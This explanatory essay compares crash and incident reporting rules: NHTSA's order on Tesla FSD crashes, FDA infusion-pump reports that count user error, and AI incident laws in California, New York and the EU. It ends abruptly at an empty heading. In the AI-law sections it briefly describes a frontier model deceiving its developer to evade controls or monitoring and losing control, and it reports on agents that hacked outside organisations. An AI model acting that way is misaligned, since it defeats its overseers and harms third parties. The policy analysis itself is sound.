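Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), a tow was enough to require a five-day report for both automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. The current text, amended in 2025, keeps that rule only for ADS. Tesla's own safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (FSD) use different criteria from both versions of the order.

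| Rule | How recently the system must have been on | Is a tow enough? | Does the example count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2, before 16 June 2025 | 30 seconds | Yes | Yes, report within five days |
| Level 2, now | 30 seconds | No | No |
| ADS, now | 30 seconds | Yes | Yes, report within five days |
| Tesla's FSD collision statistics | 5 seconds | No | No |

NHTSA justifies the stricter treatment of ADS by pointing out that these systems do all the driving themselves. That is reasonable, but it makes correct classification more important. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the published data, acknowledges that companies filing under earlier versions sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa. Before June 2025, such an error would have put the guardrail crash in the wrong table, but now it could mean that NHTSA never hears of the crash.

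The amendment also narrowed the rule on pedestrians and cyclists. The rule previously covered any crash to which one of them had allegedly contributed, but now it applies only if a vehicle strikes one of them. If a Level 2 car swerves around a cyclist and hits a parked van, the company no longer has to report the crash unless an air bag opens or someone goes to hospital.

These changes make it harder to compare Level 2 crash reports from before and after June 2025. A fall in the number of reports could come from safer software or from the new criteria. NHTSA could estimate the effect of the new criteria by applying them to its older reports.

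### Five seconds or thirty?

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. It says this allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Tesla would not count the guardrail crash against FSD, and would presumably count it as manual driving if it recorded it at all. If so, a driver who takes over from failing software and crashes six seconds later would slightly raise the crash rate for manual driving.

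The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, wants NHTSA to adopt a five-second limit and notes that a European reporting rule for driver assistance uses the same figure. NHTSA is keeping 30 seconds for now, to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who misunderstand whether the system is on. It also wants reports to remain comparable with earlier ones, although its other changes have already made that harder.

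Evidence from real crashes suggests that five seconds is often too short. In an investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA could measure how long a hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, more than ten. A crash can thus start to develop well before Tesla's five-second window begins. The figures do not include how often Autopilot had switched off in the meantime, so we cannot use them to work out how many crashes Tesla's method leaves out. The AAA Foundation's "AutonoDrive" experiment also found that some drivers take longer than five seconds to respond to an alert.

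A 30-second window can also include crashes that have nothing to do with the automation. A car travelling at 62 miles an hour covers about 830 metres in that time, so a driver may switch the system off, leave the motorway and then make an ordinary mistake. Reporting such a crash to a regulator looking for possible defects takes little work, about two hours by NHTSA's estimate, but counting it in a published crash rate would be unfair to the software. Tesla could address both concerns by publishing its rates for each window. It already has to identify the serious crashes that fall within 30 seconds to report them to NHTSA.

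The guardrail crash also shows a problem with Tesla's comparison between FSD and the average American driver. Tesla defines a "major" collision as one in which an air bag or similar restraint deploys, but it estimates the national average from government data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A crash that leads to a tow but deploys no restraint can therefore count against the average driver but not against FSD. The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, found no sign that Tesla had adjusted for this.

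Tesla acknowledges that the two data sources differ and prefers to compare FSD with manual driving in its own cars, where the same definition of a major collision applies to both. In the first ten months of 2025, Tesla recorded 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles with FSD in North America, compared with 0.213 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. This is a better comparison and the difference is large, but it still depends on the five-second rule. Tesla also concedes that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, all of which may influence when people choose to use FSD.

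### What Tesla withholds from the public

NHTSA receives full crash reports and publishes them every month, but lets companies claim three items as confidential business information: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for), and the narrative (a written description of the crash). The earlier order called the first item "hardware and software versions". NHTSA now explicitly includes a trade name in that item, so a company can keep the public from learning which product was driving.

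*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the news site Electrek, found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its crash narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none. Tesla filed roughly 85% of the industry's reports for Level 2 systems, and on virtually all of them it also withheld the software version and whether the system was within its operating domain. Without the version, outsiders cannot use the reports to compare Autopilot with FSD or to see whether an update reduced a particular kind of crash.

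Lambert's team is trying to identify fatal crashes by matching the information that remains, such as the city, month, vehicle and time, to local news stories. Many of these stories described the crash as an ordinary accident. This method can recover some cases, but it is slow and works only where a journalist or the police recorded enough detail.

Redaction also makes it harder to judge the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. Fortune (2026) reported that they had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, about eight times the human rate on one estimate. The comparison is rough because ADS companies must report some minor bumps that human drivers may never report. The narratives Tesla withholds could show how many of the 14 crashes were minor and how many were someone else's fault, which might help its case.

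Protecting some technical details is reasonable because they could help a competitor. Treating a description of a car drifting across a lane as a trade secret is much harder to justify, especially when large rivals publish their own descriptions. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have redacted. A properly filed confidentiality claim keeps the information hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it, so a company benefits from any delay.

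### Late and missing reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports came months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Whether this excuses the delay depends on the definition of notice. If the cars had sent Tesla the data and its software failed to process it, Tesla arguably had notice and missed its deadline. If the data never arrived, the reporting period may not have started.

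Koopman argued that people should treat any claim based on Tesla's crash rates as suspect at least until NHTSA finished its investigation. Koopman adds that, in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, Tesla denied having a crash report that the car had sent. Tesla has also said that it received no data from several fatal crashes because the cars were too badly damaged, which would make automatic reporting least reliable for some of the worst crashes.

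Other companies know much less about their cars. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

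The definition of notice has a serious weakness. It covers a very broad range of information that reaches a company, but it does not require the company to look for any. NHTSA warns that a carmaker with good data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. A company that collects little data can look safer and also has less paperwork. Some of Tesla's 85% share probably reflects how much Tesla knows about its crashes and how much people use its systems, so the share is poor evidence that Tesla's cars are more dangerous.

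Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company technically able to receive data from its cars to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, responding that it already includes information from any source, not only vehicle data. That does not answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source until it saw the post. Requiring companies to look for crashes would cost more, and NHTSA would have to decide how much data an ordinary car should send its maker. It could start by requiring only that any company already receiving data from a system also record air-bag deployments.

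### The case for a narrower order

NHTSA has good reasons for some of its cuts to the reporting requirements. Under the earlier order, a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet operator might each report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. The order also required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, so they needed staff on call at weekends, although NHTSA often did not begin its follow-up for several days. Companies also had to file monthly reports even when they had nothing to report.

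NHTSA estimates that the annual burden on companies has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208, a drop of nearly 40%. The agency attributes the drop partly to the new rules and partly to better estimates of the work and more efficient companies. It estimates the remaining labour cost at about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry, which is very little for an early warning of defects in millions of cars.

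The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the estimate far too low, because companies have to check every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. Under other rules, carmakers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Driver assistance is also spreading, with roughly half of new vehicles offering a Level 2 system by the 2025 model year. The point about checking is sound, but the Alliance does not give its own estimate of the hours. It also wants the order to exclude Level 2 systems, arguing that NHTSA would still hear about problems through owners' complaints and the older early-warning reports.

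Removing Level 2 systems from the order would go too far. The early-warning reports do not identify cars with driving automation, and an owner who complains may not know which system was active. NHTSA has kept Level 2 in the order because crash reports on these systems have informed numerous investigations, including one into traffic violations by FSD.

The tow rule is harder to judge. A crash that needs a tow truck but opens no air bag may still involve the same software fault as a fatal one, so cost is a weaker reason for ignoring it than for ending duplicate reports. NHTSA says it concentrated on the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. It could support this by publishing how many of its Level 2 investigations relied on crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed.

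### Renewal and a permanent rule

The current order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. Because the order collects information from companies, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which last granted it for three years in March 2023. Federal law does not require anyone to answer such a request unless it has a valid approval number, so a lapse could make the order harder to enforce. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval for another three years. It had received 14 comments, most in favour of renewal, and decided to leave the order's text unchanged.

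NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but had not published a proposal by then. It says it will reconsider the 30-second window during that process and would welcome more research. One comment raised concerns about misleading marketing of driver assistance. NHTSA treated marketing as outside the scope of the renewal, though it uses the crash data to judge whether companies design for foreseeable misuse.

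The industry agrees that a reporting system of this size should go through formal rulemaking, but wants the result to replace state reporting requirements. NHTSA likewise wants to reduce what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. A single set of forms would save companies work, but if it displaced California's rules, the public could lose the state's published crash reports and have to rely more on a federal database in which companies can redact the crash narrative.

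## Medical device reports that count user error

NHTSA's crash-reporting order mostly avoids the question of cause by using a test of whether the automation was on in the 30 seconds before a crash. That test would not work in a hospital. Most people who spend even a few hours in one encounter an infusion pump, according to *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010), a report by the medical technology association AAMI. Many patients therefore die while using a pump that had nothing to do with their deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has to ask whether the device played some part. Its reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, sets a low threshold for that connection and expressly includes mistakes by the user.

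An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse usually enters on a keypad. Suppose a nurse means to enter 10 millilitres an hour of a painkiller but types 100. The pump correctly delivers the drug at the rate entered, and the patient dies.

### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The manufacturer would still have to report this death, even if it thought the nurse was entirely to blame. Under *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it "was or may have been a factor". The definition lists failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labelling and user error. Including labelling means that it also covers a faultless machine with confusing instructions.

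A company does not have to report an incident if it has information that would lead someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. The company must keep that information on file, where FDA staff can inspect it. The rule does not require the qualified person to be independent of the company, so the exception leaves some room for judgments that favor the company.

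The definition of "malfunction" matters most when nobody has come to harm. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include "all claims made in the labeling". If a manufacturer states in the labeling that its pump sounds an alarm whenever a dose exceeds a set limit, a pump that stays silent above that limit has malfunctioned. This is true even if the pump operated as its engineers designed it, with an alarm that doesn't cover the drug in use.

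But the two definitions can exclude near misses caused by user error. If the nurse notices the extra zero in time, nobody is injured, and the pump has probably not malfunctioned, because it accepted the number as intended. User error therefore triggers a mandatory report only when it may have led to death or serious injury. The FDA also accepts voluntary reports of near misses, which could reveal a confusing keypad before anyone dies.

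Filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees contributed to the event, and the company may expressly deny it. It can therefore report the death and blame the nurse in the same document. Experience at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, suggests that protection from blame encourages reporting. AAMI's report records that "close call" reports there increased 900-fold after the agency set up a patient safety centre in 1999 to encourage reporting without punishment. (The centre also changed much else, and the starting number was presumably very small.)

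The deadlines depend on who is reporting and how urgent the problem is.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | A death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one the FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
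| Hospital or similar facility | A death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices have no duty under the rule. Manufacturers must act on information from any source, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* They must also investigate each event, evaluate its cause and try to obtain any information the hospital left out. These duties go further than NHTSA's definition of notice, under which Ford could wait for news of a crash to reach it. But a pump manufacturer's duty to investigate also begins only when it learns of an event.

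### The infusion pump review of 2010

In April 2010 the FDA announced its findings from infusion pump reports. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) puts the total at about 56,000 reports from 2005 through 2009. In the same period, companies conducted 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class.

The number of deaths is less certain. The white paper does not give one, and the FDA's accompanying press release mentions "more than 500 deaths". Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, gave a figure of 710 at a news briefing, American Medical News (2010) reported. AAMI repeated that figure after a meeting it held with the FDA that October. The two numbers are compatible, but the agency does not appear to have explained why they differ. These deaths were reported in connection with a pump, but the pump did not necessarily cause them.

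*FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* (Stobbe, 2010) reports that people had attributed many drug pump problems to human error in the past, and that some doctors and nurses thought they had mistyped. A news report, *F.D.A. Steps Up Oversight of Infusion Pumps* (2010), says manufacturers blamed most problems on staff entering the wrong data. The FDA's white paper does not count the reports that blamed a user, so we can't tell how common such blame was.

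The FDA concluded that many of the problems appeared to come from design and engineering, which could cause harm directly or "contribute to user error". In one software fault, called key bounce, a pump sometimes registered one press of a key as several, so a nurse who correctly typed 10 could give a patient 100. Anyone who later saw 100 on the screen would probably conclude that the nurse had mistyped, and the nurse might think so too.

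In another example, a pump's screen did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who entered 154 pounds as 154 kilograms would cause the pump to calculate a dose for someone more than twice as heavy. Unlike with key bounce, calling this "user error" would be accurate, but it would be incomplete because a clearer screen would probably have prevented the mistake.

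Investigators may need a long time to tell such cases apart. The National Academies describe a death involving a pump that failed because a software upgrade had introduced a small coding error. The manufacturer had difficulty reproducing the fault but eventually did. In 2014 guidance, the FDA noted that some manufacturers had reported the problem with a pump as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these cases to correctable design faults. If the rule had required reports only once the cause was known, the agency might not have received these reports.

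Not all the evidence supports the FDA's emphasis on design. An FDA advisory panel on insulin pumps agreed that user-related issues outweighed technological ones, according to MDedge's *News From the FDA*. Patients often operate these pumps at home, so the panel could be right about insulin pumps even if design matters more in hospitals. The FDA has also cautioned that conclusions from its report database may be unsound because the entries are incomplete. The defects the FDA described are good evidence that design contributed to some deaths and injuries, but nobody can use the reports to calculate what share design caused.

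After the review, the FDA asked manufacturers for more engineering detail and for tests in the settings where the pumps would be used. It also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and found that their results improved over time, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. The FDA's 2014 guidance defines the "infusion pump system" to include the user and the surroundings as well as the machine. A manufacturer that follows this guidance has to plan for a tired nurse on a noisy ward instead of treating the nurse as an outside cause of failure.

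### Missing, vague and late reports

Many events never reach the FDA. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had encountered device-related harm, but only 17% had ever reported any. The results varied greatly between surveys and may not represent American hospitals, but they suggest that under-reporting is common.

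The reports that do arrive are often uninformative. Between 2006 and 2009, the FDA received 16,849 reports about insulin pumps, including 310 deaths. Most did not describe what was wrong with the pump, and the most common device problem listed was "unknown", at 20%. Pat Baird, an engineer at the pump manufacturer Baxter, reviewed more than 1,000 records on several kinds of infusion pump for the AAMI meeting. He found that even the most serious cases sometimes lacked basic facts, and that reports of injuries contained much more information than reports of deaths.

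Baird also found that "use error" was too broad to be much help. One common mistake was entering the right number in the wrong field, which a designer could make harder by changing the screen. A report that records only "use error" satisfies the definition in Part 803, but a designer can't tell from it what to change.

Manufacturers also do not always examine the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that they had reportedly evaluated it in only 37% of about 5.1 million reports filed from 2015 to 2019. A manufacturer can investigate an event in other ways, such as by questioning the hospital, but it will find a fault like key bounce much more easily by examining the pump.

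*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. It found that 13.6% were late (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*), and about 9.1% came after more than 180 days (HealthDay, *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 2025). Other reports had missing or invalid dates, so no one can check whether they were late. Including these, nearly 30% of reports were not demonstrably filed on time (Schneider, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, 2025).

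Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). The FDA could therefore reduce the problem considerably by focusing on a few companies. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues that better reports would not be enough, and that regulators should also search routine health records for signs of harm.

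The FDA allowed some of the gaps in the public record. Part 803 lets it exempt companies from filing individual reports or let them report less often. For about two decades, it used this power to let some manufacturers send summaries that did not appear in its public database. It ended the programme in 2019 and released the old summaries, which covered more than five million events. Until then, a doctor who searched the database for a device could have found a few reports and wrongly concluded that the device rarely failed.

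### Software, AI and a product's stated purpose

Searches for software failures can mislead in a similar way. The database contained only 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under the product codes for stand-alone medical software. These codes exclude software built into another device, so the FDA would file a case of key bounce under infusion pumps. The number is small mainly because of how the agency classifies products, so it is not evidence that medical software is safe.

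The FDA has since changed how it reviews software before sale. In June 2023 it issued new guidance on the documents manufacturers should submit, and it generally expects the more detailed level of documentation for infusion pumps. Congress had also authorized it in December 2022 to approve certain device changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make changes within its limits, such as retraining an AI model, without applying again.

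This moves the version boundary for approval, but not the duty to report. If a retrained model contributes to a death, the manufacturer has to report it whether or not the FDA approved the change in advance. Noticing the harm is harder. Suppose a company claims on its label that its AI finds 95% of tumours in a certain kind of scan. One missed tumour does not disprove this, because the claim allows for five misses in every hundred tumours. A hospital would need to follow up many patients to discover that an update had raised the misses to eight in every hundred. If a delayed diagnosis seriously injures a patient, the company may have to report that case anyway, but only if somebody connects the injury with the AI.

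Part 803 applies only to medical devices, and whether a product legally counts as one in the United States depends largely on its intended use. A 2016 law excluded software from this category if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's policy is not to enforce its device rules, including Part 803, for other low-risk products intended for general wellness.

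Two sleep apps could therefore run the same AI and have different reporting duties. Suppose one company markets its app for detecting sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, and the other promises only better rest. If both apps wrongly reassure someone whose condition then becomes life-threatening, the first company would probably have to report the event and the second would not. Tesla's argument that its software is Level 2 because of what Tesla intends it to do affects which reports it must file in much the same way.

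A disclaimer alone doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, because the FDA can also infer intended use from advertising and other evidence. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, rejecting the company's view that its blood-pressure feature was a wellness product. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy to allow some wearables to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes under certain conditions. A feature's regulatory status can therefore change without any change to its code.

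For products that do count as medical devices, manufacturers still have a duty to report when they blame the user. Amazon described its Kiro outage as "user error, not AI error". The manufacturer of a pump involved in a death could write the equivalent on the report form, but would still have to submit it. The FDA can then compare that report with others from different hospitals without first deciding whether the nurse or the manufacturer was at fault. If manufacturers could have withheld every case they blamed on a nurse, the FDA would have been less likely to discover that some of the pumps were adding zeros.

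## AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU

The FDA requires a medical pump manufacturer to report a death even if the manufacturer blames the nurse. The new AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU also have no general exception for user error, but they cover far fewer kinds of harm. None would have required a report on an outage like the one involving Amazon's Kiro, and a chatbot user's suicide would probably be reportable only in the EU.

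The three laws create four duties to report, two of which applied in December 2026.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model's developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after establishing, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
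| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |

In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

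### What counts in California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
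2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

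A very large loss is therefore not enough. If an agent deleted the wrong systems and caused $2 billion in damage, its developer could argue that the mistake was neither a cyberattack nor an escape from control.

Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, records that legislators narrowed some categories in earlier versions to incidents that "actually result in harm" to meet opponents' concerns.

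Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public can file reports. The law requires the reporting system to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require the system to collect the model's name or version, both of which NHTSA demanded from Tesla.

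California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The summary might show that three incidents occurred but not whether they all involved the same model.

"Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this fine.

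New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced most of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text, which lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, almost word for word. The main difference is when the deadline starts. A developer has 72 hours from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty limited to confirmed incidents, but legislators negotiated the stricter terms.

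This difference matters most when companies disagree about the cause. Suppose a developer is still investigating whether its model or a customer's software led to several deaths. In California, it might say that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York, it would have to report as soon as the evidence made it reasonable to believe that its model was involved, even if its investigation would take months more.

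New York also expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person, company or factor may be responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as letting companies hedge about what they and third parties controlled. The FDA similarly allows a manufacturer to file a report and deny in it that the device contributed. The New York clause lets the developer contest the blame but gives it no reason to withhold the report.

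### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act mostly regulates AI by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and operating safety components of critical infrastructure. The provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report serious incidents. A deployer that only uses the system must tell the provider and the authorities if it identifies one.

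As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. But because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a provider cannot avoid reporting by showing that the system worked as designed.

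The word "indirectly" extends the reporting duty to harm that an AI system causes through a human decision. Under the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025, a provider must report if a doctor relies on its system's wrong analysis of a scan and gives a patient harmful treatment (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). On this reading, the "poor investigative work" that Detroit's police chief blamed for a false accusation would not by itself remove the duty to report the faulty face-recognition match behind it.

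The provider must report once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can file an incomplete report first, and must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps preserve the exact configuration that was running. If Grok had been a high-risk system, xAI would have had to inform a regulator before deleting and testing instructions in a way that might destroy evidence.

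Some sectors already have their own reporting rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms need to file an additional AI report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to changes that postponed most of the high-risk rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and the remaining deadlines move to August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The article on incident reports is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates.

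A system already on the market when the EU's high-risk rules take effect comes under them only if its design later changes significantly (public authorities' systems have a separate deadline). This gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor.

### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect a separate duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model, a tenth of California's threshold. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* notes that the Commission has published a separate form for these reports.

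The Act sets no fixed reporting deadlines for such models, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Developers that sign the relevant chapter promise to submit a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on these models in August 2026 and used them within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the Commission's first demands for information from leading developers and links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office later questioned the two companies about agents that had hacked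 outside organisations, after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

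Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that much of the Act concerns products on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models had not been released. OpenAI's notification at least gave the regulator an early account of the hack while that question was open.

### Must the maker of a component report?

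The California and New York laws require the developer of a frontier model to report critical safety incidents. If a travel company builds an agent around another company's frontier model and the agent is involved in such an incident, the model's developer has to report it. Unless the travel company is also a frontier developer, it has no duty to report, even if its own scaffold caused most of the harm.

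The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, apply to the whole system. The company that sells the finished agent has to report incidents, and a component supplier has to give that company the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement. But if the component is one of the most capable general-purpose models, its developer has its own duty to report. The AI Office and a national authority could then receive separate accounts of the same event, one from the model's developer and one from the agent's seller. NHTSA found that duplicate crash reports added little, but these accounts could be more useful because the two companies would often hold different logs.

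California and New York make one exception that helps developers who blame the scaffold. A catastrophic risk does not include harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This is sensible when, for example, a model writes a correct command and faulty software sends it to the wrong power station. But even when the scaffold sets off the harm, a model can contribute materially by responding badly to a dangerous instruction. xAI's statement that its faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model" would therefore not have met this test on its own.

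However, neither state defines "materially", and the developer makes the first judgment. The exception applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer could not use it to avoid reporting a loss of control that injured someone.

### When does a modified version count as new?

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. It can therefore set a high threshold and update a model many times without a new report, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o in 2025. A large developer that ignores its published test can be fined under the same provision that the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relies on. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish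 a framework, so for them the phrase has no written test. New York's law uses the same wording.

A developer must report any critical safety incident involving "one or more of its frontier models", whatever the model's version or name, so the duty does not depend on this boundary. Developers also cannot stay below the computing threshold by dividing training into numbered versions, because they must add the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the original total.

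The law is less clear about models that someone else has changed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The enacted law contains no such statement. Their concern was reasonable, since a developer may know almost nothing about a stranger's altered copy. But the burden is limited because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

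For high-risk systems, the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count, which resembles the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices. The provider has to assess a substantially modified system again, even if its name and version number stay the same.

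Another company can become the responsible provider if it sells a high-risk system under its own brand, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, if the dental wholesaler used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to report serious incidents itself.

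The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, though it must still cooperate with the new provider. It doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A line in the product's terms can therefore limit what the new provider, and investigators who rely on its records, can learn. This exemption is fair for a company that never wanted its chatbot to screen job applicants, but less so for one that forbids this use in its terms while advertising to recruiters.

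For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so renaming an update would not end the duty to report. Another company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few customers will do that, so the original developer usually keeps its duties.

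### Does misuse remove the duty?

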